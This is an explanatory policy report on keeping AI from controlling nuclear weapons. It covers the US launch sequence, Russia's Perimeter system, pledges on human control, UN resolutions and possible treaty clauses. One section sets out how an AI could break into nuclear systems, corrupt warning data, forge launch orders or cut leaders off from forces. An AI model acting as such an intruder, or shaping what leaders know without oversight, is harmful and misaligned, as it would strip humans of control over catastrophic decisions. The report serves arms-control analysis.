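# Arms Control to Keep AI from Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Pledges, Incident Channels and Crisis Protocols

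## How nuclear launch decisions are made and where AI could enter

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs a way to detect an attack, decide whether to use its weapons, and send orders to the crews who fire them. The people, sensors, networks and procedures that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Computers have been part of NC3 since the 1950s, and the US military now wants to add artificial intelligence (AI). Several governments have declared that humans will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have signed no treaty to that effect and have not agreed on what human control means or how to verify it. Whether rivals could turn the principle into arms control depends first on what happens between a sensor's alarm and a missile's launch.

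Nuclear command, control and communications has two parts. Command and control is the exercise of authority: planning, monitoring the situation, deciding and directing the forces. Communications, command posts and other equipment carry that authority to where it takes effect. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, takes this distinction from American doctrine in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Software that reroutes a message around a jammed satellite affects communications, while software that ranks a president's options affects command itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems must meet what *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists,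 calls the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise.

### The American launch sequence

The American launch procedure is the best publicly documented. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs how it would unfold, minute by minute, during a Russian missile attack on the United States. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for the Minuteman, the American land-based missile, and the National Security Archive (2019) regards him as the most persistent and well-informed critic of the country's readiness to launch quickly.

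| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and alerts warning teams |
| 4 | The teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
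| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room writes and sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order's codes, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
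| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode on American soil |

The warning teams want two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radar. On Blair's timetable, though, the first briefing comes before the radars have detected anything, and the radar data arrive while the president is weighing a response.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president has sole authority to order a launch. Advisers in the conference may give advice, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) reports that key people often failed to join the call in time during exercises and real incidents, and that sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the line. A military aide keeps the war plans close to the president in a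 briefcase called the "football". Accounts differ on whether it also holds communications gear; Hays says it does and Blair says it doesn't. The president's identity code is on a card called the "biscuit", and checking it takes seconds.

The launch order is shorter than a tweet. It specifies the war plan and the time of the strike, and it contains a code to unlock the weapons and another that must match one in the crews' safes. It goes out over several channels at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio that reaches submarines under water. Two people must act together at each critical step of the launch. If the codes match, the crews assume that the order came from the president. But the war room and its backup centres hold those codes, so a match proves only that the message came from one of them, not who decided to launch. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic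 Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. A land-based missile cannot be recalled after it leaves its silo.

Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. The timetable is meant to make this possible, since Russian warheads could destroy the American silos from about minute 27. US officials often prefer the term "launch under attack". In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that term misleading because the American missiles would leave before any warhead had exploded. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first explosions or wait until the entire attack is over.

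A missile from Russian territory needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast about 15. In the shorter case, Blair wrote, the president's briefing might last 30 seconds and the deliberation six minutes or less. He called this "jamming" the president, and he wanted to abolish both launch on warning and the silo missiles that create the need for it. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required. They granted that short windows raise the risk of miscalculation, but argued that a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information, that many plausible crises would allow hours or days, and that the ability to launch promptly makes an attack less attractive. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the deterrence is worth the danger.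 The study also recommends better tools for showing a president the essential information quickly, which may matter more for AI because shortage of time is the most natural argument for putting more software into the chain.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about military AI use terms from engineering to describe human control. A human is *in the loop* when a system cannot act until a person authorises the action, and *on the loop* when the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. A human is *out of the loop* when no person has a chance to approve or stop the action. An American launch currently has people in the loop at several points, from the officers who assess the warning to the crews who turn the keys. Su and colleagues found that governments use these terms without a shared definition, and some would accept a person supervising the system where others expect a person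 to authorise each action.

Even the strictest arrangement, keeping a human in the loop, may achieve little. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a fully automated system that takes in satellite and radar data and delivers a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader still decides, but knows only what the system provides. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, a habit known as automation bias, and accidents have happened when operators did not understand their equipment. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, point to the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with humans in the loop both times.

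### Where AI is in use or planned

Most proposed uses of AI are for decision support, in which software sorts or interprets information or recommends actions but does not give the order. Early warning is the obvious place for it because automation there is decades old. By the 1970s, American satellites could already pick out missile exhaust from background clutter without human help. Hays reports that the US military is exploring AI to combine data from many sensors and to distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using it to track missiles in cluttered surroundings. If that worked, fewer false alarms would reach the president and the conference would have more time. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) still described existing early warning as semi-automated and treated AI's effect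 on it as still in the future.

AI use is further along in intelligence. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance imagery, and the US military routinely uses AI on satellite pictures and drone video. These systems are not part of nuclear command, but their output can end up in a nuclear briefing. Depp and Scharre show how much the wording of that output might matter, using the example of an algorithm that can recognise a missile being fuelled. If the screen reads "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. If it reads "preparing to launch", the software has added a conclusion about intent that the picture does not support.

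One possible use of AI is in planning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays expects something like a war game running in near real time to estimate how an adversary might respond to each American move. In communications, AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute traffic faster than operators can. The design of the satellites that will replace the current hardened constellation in the 2030s could accommodate this use of AI.

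AI-based targeting has already been used in war. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. That figure comes from one official on one side of the conflict, but it is much shorter than the American timetable, and Su and colleagues see so little time as a strong incentive for Pakistan to automate its own response.

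Nuclear-armed states keep secret how much AI they use in nuclear command itself. Hays, writing in January 2026, found no explicit American decision to put AI into the critical decision points. Shanahan, in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to place it directly in NC3 or in formal decision procedures. These findings are only modestly reassuring, because outsiders can see so little. Shanahan worried more about adjacent systems. Government offices were already piloting language models, and a paragraph drafted by a model could be copied from one assessment to another until it reached nuclear planners who didn't know its source. He wanted a rule requiring analysts to disclose when they used language models.

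### Delegation and intrusion

AI could gain control over nuclear weapons in two ways. A state might give AI too much control, deliberately or out of habit. Or an AI might break into nuclear systems and interfere with warning, orders or communications, whether or not a government had told it to.

Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders extensive advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and Washington withdrew most of it at the end of the Cold War. This practice, called pre-delegation, is meant to ensure that an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the leadership. The Soviet Union reportedly built a machine for the same purpose in the 1980s. According to Depp and Scharre, this system, Perimeter, uses a network of sensors to look for signs of a nuclear attack. If someone has activated the system and the sensors are triggered, it waits a set time for a signal from senior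 commanders. If none comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty.

Perimeter, often called a "dead hand", still requires a human to launch. It automates the earlier decision that the leaders are gone and that someone else may now fire. This arrangement gives leaders less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because they know that retaliation will follow regardless. But it also shortens the path from an accident to a launch. If the sensors err while the line to headquarters is dead, a junior officer receives the authority to start a nuclear war and apparent proof that one has already begun.

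Most of this description is unconfirmed, and Russian statements about the system are brief. Senior officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018, but it is unclear from those words what was improved, whether the improvement involved AI, or how much discretion the officer has.

A false alarm in 1983 showed what a person can contribute. The partly automated Soviet warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. His role was to assess the warning, roughly minute 4 in Blair's timetable, not to decide whether to launch. One of his reasons for reporting a malfunction was that the early-warning radars showed nothing, which a program that required confirmation from a second type of sensor could also have caught. His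 other reason was that an American attack with so few missiles made no sense. That judgment required some idea of how an enemy would behave, which the satellite data did not contain.

A human check is not enough by itself. Petrov had a separate source of information and enough freedom to disbelieve the computer, and an officer with neither would have passed the alarm on. An American false alarm from November 1979 is harder to judge. A training tape had somehow got into a working warning computer, and a realistic tape supplies all the sensor readings that a real attack would produce. Lin thinks an AI combining those readings would "almost certainly" have reported an attack. That assumes the AI had no other information, and a designer could presumably do better. But Lin is right that a person or system has to be able to check the alarm against a source other than those readings.

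An intruder would aim at these checks. It could corrupt the data that a warning system learns from, feed the system false readings, or cut the link between a leader and the forces. With a system like Perimeter, false readings and a severed link would together be enough to transfer launch authority. An intruder could also try to forge launch orders, since crews verify the codes but cannot verify that the president sent them. In 2018, Blair looked favourably on a proposal by the scholars Betts and Waxman that the defence secretary should confirm that an order for first use came from the president, partly because this would guard against a cyber intrusion that imitated such an order. A government can promise not to delegate launch authority, but addressing intrusion also calls for promises about other countries' systems and a way to communicate when it is unclear who is responsible.

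### Arms control and confidence-building measures

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit weapons or their use, through a binding treaty or a political commitment. A confidence-building measure is an agreed step, usually voluntary, that reduces secrecy or misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. An agreement between Russia and the United States that neither would operate anything like Perimeter would be arms control, because each would give up an option. If they agreed only to explain to each other when and how such a system is switched on, that would be a confidence-building measure, and Russia could keep Perimeter. A government's own announcement that humans will always make the launch decision is neither, because no rival has agreed to anything.

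Past nuclear agreements mostly covered things a satellite could photograph, such as silos and submarines under construction. Lin doubts that limits on software could ever be checked in a comparable way. Confidence-building measures need less checking because nobody gives up a capability, but they still depend on trust. If a country tells a rival that its own warning system has malfunctioned, the message is useful only if the rival believes it, and the rival may have only a few minutes to decide.

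## What nuclear powers have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons or over the decision to use them. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, collected these statements in a July 2026 factsheet, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The group describes a "broad but loose consensus" but found no agreed definitions or limits, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice. Some governments have promised to keep humans involved from the first warning to the launch, while others have spoken only of the decision to launch.

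### The wording of 2022

In 2021 an American advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted Washington to discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crises. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. He said the pledge slipped into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had more pressing things to worry about.

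The earliest official pledge on the Association's list came from Britain, which promised in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever AI its strategic systems might use. Two months later, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint working paper to a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The paper committed the three governments to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use.

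The American posture review followed in October. It promised a human "in the loop" for the same critical actions whenever a president decides to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Taken literally, this is stricter than the joint paper, since "control and involvement" might mean only supervision. But the Pentagon had defined "in the loop" for weapons, where an operator must select and authorise each target. What a person must authorise is less clear when a system is interpreting satellite data.

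The three-power wording spread in September 2024 at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. About 100 countries attended, and 60 adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which repeats the passage on human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions and calls that control "especially crucial". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China and Russia, two of the most important governments, did not. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign, and that Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine.

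### The sentence China accepted

The White House had been pressing China for some time to make the commitment, and disclosed before the Seoul summit that Beijing had refused. On 16 November 2024, two months after the summit, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their affirmation left out the earlier wording about informing and executing that decision.

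Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior official for arms control on the US National Security Council, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that this took Washington a couple of years. He called it "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the American pledge. Each government put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting. Vaddi counted that as a win by the standards of US-China arms control diplomacy, but said, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." McGuire also valued it, because Chinese officials rarely say anything about nuclear policy.

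China returned to the subject in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. Its government wrote that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". This wording applies to more than nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. It does not mention the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the word "relevant" lets Beijing choose which systems are covered.

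### What "the decision to use" leaves out

Blair's timetable for an American launch shows the difference between the two formulas most clearly. From about minute 10 to minute 17.5, the president deliberates and chooses. The warning and briefing before that inform the decision, and the launch order and the crews' work afterward execute it.

Suppose the United States automated everything except the president's choice, so that software judged whether an attack was under way, ranked the possible responses, and transmitted the president's order. This would be compatible with the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed, because a human would still have made the decision. But it would break the 2022 pledge, which requires a person at every critical step before and after that choice.

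The narrower wording, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, leaves out the kind of human judgment that mattered most in 1983, when Stanislav Petrov assessed a warning but had no say over a launch. If the Soviet Union had replaced him with a program that passed every alarm up the chain of command, humans would still have controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons.

There is a similar gap after the decision. Vaddi imagined a president approving a general strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and hit their own targets. No American nuclear delivery system works this way now, and he was thinking about 30 years ahead. In his example, the president has decided to use nuclear weapons, but nobody has approved the individual strikes. McGuire would insist on a human for the first use of a nuclear weapon, but he expected later decisions to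 be delegated, perhaps even to AI, because by then "all bets are off". Someone who holds that view may accept the narrow wording but find the broad one hard to honour in a war.

McGuire also warned against confusing a ban on AI decisions with a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command. He thought the latter "profoundly wrong", since he expects AI to be very useful for early warning. The broad formula allows this use, since software may sort sensor data as long as a person remains responsible for each critical action. The broad formula is better, but perhaps not by as much as it looks, because none of the three governments listed the actions it considers "critical". A government could classify the merging of radar and satellite data as routine, automate it, and still claim to be keeping its promise.

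### American law and the 2026 national reports

The US Congress has written a version of the principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 declares it American policy that AI should not undermine the long-standing principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons takes "positive human actions". This protects the last part of the launch sequence, where people turn keys, but does not cover the warning or the briefing. It is the only commitment described here that is a statute, but it declares what "should" happen and prohibits nothing. The section also creates no obligation to any other country, and a later Congress could repeal it.

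The United States, Russia and France each described their policies in national reports before the 2026 NPT review conference. In its May 2026 report, the Trump administration promised that a human would always stay in the loop when officials inform and execute a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The Association reads this as a reaffirmation of Biden's policy, and in substance it probably is. But the new text omits the phrase "all actions critical to" from the 2022 version, which required a human for each critical action. A human somewhere in the process of informing the president could be enough to satisfy the 2026 text. The administration may only have wanted a shorter sentence, but if the wording ever became the basis of a treaty, negotiators would have to settle which version Washington meant.

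France only referred back to the joint commitment of 2022. Russia said that human judgment and involvement have a "decisive role" in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders, though this wording comes from an unofficial machine translation and may be inexact. The Russian statement is broad and doesn't specify any step that a person must perform. It would be hard to show that even Perimeter breaches it, because an officer still carries out the launch and the leadership could claim that it exercised oversight by switching the system on.

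NPT members can turn separate national positions into a common one by adopting a final document, which requires consensus. They failed to do so in 2022. Austria's delegate later said that disagreements on unrelated matters had blocked agreed language, including some on nuclear risks, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The 2026 conference also failed to adopt a final document, so the three reports remain each government's description of its own policy.

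India and Pakistan are outside the NPT and have made their statements in other forums. Indian Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan, in a submission to the United Nations, supported "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan has formally gone further than India by also endorsing the Seoul blueprint, which is worded more broadly. It is unclear whether the promise would hold under a warning as short as the one in May 2025.

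The Association's factsheet lists no statement by Israel or North Korea. Either government may have made one that it omits, but their votes at the United Nations are on record.

The table sorts the main statements by the part of the launch process in which they promise a human role.

| Statement | Informing the decision | The decision itself | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Every critical action | Yes | Every critical action |
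| US posture review, October 2022 | Every critical action | Yes | Every critical action |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Every critical action | Yes | Every critical action |
| US and China, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | No | Yes, by the president | Yes |
| China, November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | "Relevant" weapons systems |
| India, February 2026 | No | Yes | No |
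| US national report, May 2026 | Yes, extent unclear | Yes | Yes, extent unclear |
| Russian national report, 2026 | Unclear | "Decisive role" | Unclear |

### The vote at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. It opens by citing the dangers of shorter decision times, automation bias, and AI systems that malfunction, hallucinate or are compromised by intruders. The preamble quotes both formulas and attributes the narrow one to China and the United States and the broad one to France and Britain. It does not mention that the United States had also joined the broad one.

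The resolution has four operative paragraphs:

- The Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to inform other governments voluntarily about how they implement them.
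- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although most had already accepted the resolution's central demand in some form.

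Their reasons differed. Russia told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that nuclear uses of AI could not be separated from the wider strategic balance and that nuclear-armed states should first discuss them among themselves. It also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on basic terms. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises the other explanations. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command systems, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan thought the resolution too narrow because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. It also complained that the sponsors had overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run these systems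 and what they disclose.

India explained its abstention too, but RSIS does not report its reasons. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea. Israel's delegate spoke before the vote, but only about three other resolutions.

The Western complaint is accurate, but it is a weak reason for voting no. The preamble mentions possible benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as better verification, and not for early warning or communications. Australia, an American ally, also wanted more balance and more about the opportunities, but it voted in favour. Its delegate pointed out that the resolution supported commitments that China, France, Britain and the United States had already made.

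RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers feared even a non-binding resolution would create expectations about their conduct. This seems right to me about the second paragraph, since a government that publishes how it keeps humans in control reveals something about its command system to its rivals. The first paragraph also goes further than any joint statement by nuclear powers, because it covers entire systems instead of critical actions or a single decision.

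Reaching Critical Will lists separate votes on only two paragraphs. The preamble's passage on the technical failings of AI passed by 104 votes to 7 with 47 abstentions, and the decision to return to the subject in 2026 passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. There was no separate vote on the demand for human control. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, understandably see "grave danger" in the opposition of nuclear-armed states, but the votes are better evidence that these governments did not want the United Nations to supervise the subject than that they had given up on human control. The United States repeated its own pledge about five months later.

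The United States made its objections to the forum explicit in 2025, when it voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general. It had supported a similar text in 2024, but now argued that the measure could lead towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Only Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against it. The resolution passed with 167 votes and led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. This was the first such meeting on military AI under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

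Neither resolution is legally binding, so the nuclear-armed states that voted no or abstained have no duty to comply, even though "demands" is strong language for the Assembly.

### Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

The United States and China took up the matter again at the White House on 24 September 2026, when Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI development is "always under human control". His remark was about AI in general and did not mention nuclear weapons. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), President Donald Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign of his continued opposition to guardrails. The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents at the summit.

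The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes much the same contrast there, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control. But the next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had reached an understanding on military AI. He said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, short for "super intelligence". Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports his remarks.

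If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers far more weapons than the 2024 sentence did, because it extends to conventional operations. But it may promise less about nuclear weapons. A human who is "involved" need not be in control, and in Bessent's first sentence the SI makes the decisions. He also moved from "any military decisions" to "major" actions within a few sentences. A nuclear launch would surely count as a major action, but using an algorithm to report an incoming attack might not count as a military action.

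More importantly, the understanding rests on Bessent's word. The story AsiaOne carried relies on his television interview and cites no written text. In 2024 both governments at least published the same sentence, but a former American official still hesitated to call that an agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

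## What a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons would have to define

A government that announces its own policy can leave "human control" vague, because it alone decides what the phrase means. In a treaty, a rival would also interpret the phrase and would want to know which systems break the rule. Drafting possible clauses and testing them on particular systems is a good way to find which words need defining.

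### Three possible clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, and each asks more of governments than the one before.

- Decision clause: no AI system may decide to use nuclear weapons.
- Execution clause: a named human must authorise each step in carrying out a decision to use them.
- Information clause: no AI system may be the sole source of the warning or advice on which leaders act.

The decision clause is close to the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, and governments would give up little by accepting it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own, although they have made no formal commitment to renounce one. Lin wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody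 has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision. The clause would achieve little today, but that is a reason to agree on it soon, because governments find it easier to give up something they don't yet want.

The execution clause is stricter than the American defence act for 2025, which refers to "positive human actions" without specifying whose. The information clause covers the automated chain Lin imagined, in which the leader decides but knows only what the software reports.

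### Five test cases

Two of the test cases concern who may launch. One is a system like Perimeter, which passes launch authority to a duty officer if its sensors detect an attack and headquarters is silent, and the other is commanders who hold pre-delegated authority. Two more concern information. In one, AI filters the sensor data for early warning, and in the other, a leader or aide consults a chatbot-style adviser. The last case is an uncrewed delivery vehicle such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone, designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean.

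| Case | Decision clause | Execution clause | Information clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter-type system | Allowed, because an officer launches | Allowed, unless the transfer of authority counts as a step | Banned if the system counts as AI and the officer counts as a leader |
| Pre-delegated authority | Allowed for people, banned for an AI system | Allowed if the commanders are named | Allowed if they have a source besides AI |
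| AI-filtered early warning | Allowed | Allowed | Banned only if AI handles all the warning data |
| Chatbot-style adviser | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed alongside other advice |
| Uncrewed vehicle such as Poseidon | Allowed if people choose the target and time | Depends on whether execution ends at launch | Not affected |

The decision clause bans none of the five unless someone gives a machine the final choice. The other two clauses cover more, but in many cases whether they apply depends on undefined words such as "AI", "leaders" and "step".

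### What counts as AI

Perimeter dates from the 1980s, and Russia could reasonably argue that a network of sensors following fixed rules is not AI. But it might count as AI under a glossary that Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank, published for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. The American experts define AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as drawing conclusions. Concluding from sensor readings that an attack has happened would seem to qualify. A treaty that did not settle whether Perimeter is AI would invite a dispute over the system it most needed to cover.

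It would be better for a ban to regulate what a system may do than how engineers built it. Lin describes machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, as just another way to program computers, and so potentially usable wherever nuclear forces use them. A conventional program that transferred launch authority by mistake would be as dangerous as a neural network that did the same. A ban that used the phrase "automated system" would cover both.

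Russia has resisted wording of this kind. In a submission to the UN secretary-general on military AI, it argued that existing highly automated systems should not form a "special" category in need of immediate restrictions, and that a definition should not rest only on functions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach, defining autonomous weapons by function to include any AI involved in targeting, advising or decision-making.

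The word "only" leaves some room for compromise. A treaty could pair a function with a named type of system, for example "any automated command system that can transfer authority to launch nuclear weapons". That would cover Perimeter but not air defences or satellites. Russia would surely recognise that the wording was aimed at Perimeter.

### Who must authorise, and until when

The execution clause requires a named human. A workable text would name posts, such as the commander of a missile crew, because a list of individuals would be out of date at the next change of shift. It would also have to list the steps that need a person, because an American launch order passes through relays and encryption equipment on its way to the crews, and nobody wants an officer to approve each retransmission. A reasonable list would be choosing the strike, issuing the order, checking its codes and turning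 the keys.

Pre-delegation to people passes this test, because a general with advance authority is a human who can be named. Whether that is a flaw depends on the treaty's purpose. If the purpose is to stop machines from starting a nuclear war, pre-delegation to people is a separate problem. But Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai describes a different purpose in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026). Jiang wants Washington and Beijing to reaffirm human control to prevent "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, and so to secure the national leadership's "absolute control".

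A commander with pre-delegated authority is acting with authorisation, so pre-delegation might satisfy the first half of Jiang's formula, but it is hard to reconcile with the second. China's 2025 white paper also gives preventing "unauthorized actions" as a reason for human control. An American negotiator might therefore use "human control" to mean control by people rather than machines, while a Chinese counterpart might use it to mean control by the top leadership alone.

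Whether Poseidon complies with the execution clause depends on when execution ends. If it ends at launch, Poseidon complies as long as people choose its target and launch it. If it ends when the warhead explodes, Poseidon breaks the clause whenever it navigates or evades defences by itself. Ordinary ballistic missiles would also break the clause under this second definition, because nobody controls them for most of their flight, so it would ban most of the world's strategic weapons.

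Jiang proposes a separate ban on nuclear weapons aboard "unmanned platforms". China and the United States would first agree not to deploy them in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then extend the ban worldwide, and eventually negotiate a treaty on autonomous delivery vehicles. The term "unmanned" needs care because the American glossary from Brookings includes underwater vehicles among unmanned systems and excludes missiles, but also cites a Pentagon definition of a guided missile as "an unmanned vehicle". Jiang's proposal also moves from "unmanned" to "autonomous", which are different properties. A person can steer an unmanned drone by remote control, while a crewed submarine could carry an autonomous weapon.

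A better way to distinguish Poseidon from a missile is by travel time. Poseidon would take far longer to cross an ocean than a missile's half hour, and the war could end on the way. The American pledge of 2022 also covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association, and that word matters here, though it has had little attention. A treaty could require that people remain able to recall or disable any nuclear delivery vehicle that travels for more than, say, two hours. This threshold would exempt missiles, and the treaty would not have to define autonomy. But people would need a reliable way to communicate with a vehicle deep under water, and an intruder might forge the recall signal.

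### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Governments have been discussing human control of autonomous weapons in UN forums since 2014. Many prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" because merely pressing a button would not count. Lin concedes that the phrase has no firm definition, but thinks it is useful because it makes people ask what the human is supposed to do.

Russia does not want terms such as "meaningful human control" in the discussion at all. It wrote in one submission that such concepts "have no general relation to law" and lead only to politicised debate. In an earlier submission, on autonomous weapons, Russia objected to "meaningful human control" and the "form and degree of human involvement". In the later one, it added "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and a group of terms that includes predictability and explainability. Neither passage is specifically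 about nuclear weapons, but a nuclear treaty that used these terms would meet the same objection.

Russia is right that the phrase has no settled legal meaning, which is a reason for a treaty to define it. Russia itself calls for common terminology. The greater obstacle is how much Russia is willing to count as control. It accepts human control as "an important constraint", but wants each state to choose its own methods, which need not involve direct control. Its list of acceptable methods includes making the weapon more reliable, limiting its targets or area of operation, testing it, training its operators, and supervising its manufacture and disposal. In its submission, Russia also says that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. By that standard, a well-tested weapon supervised by another machine might count as being under human control.

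Other nuclear powers are also wary of fixed standards. Su and colleagues report that the United States largely avoids the word "control" in these discussions and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Britain says that human involvement will vary with the weapon and its surroundings. China is closer to the majority. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, finds that Chinese delegates have consistently said autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to satisfy the laws of war. Negotiations on details have been slow. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, delegates at one round argued over whether to call the weapons "lethal", and China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word.

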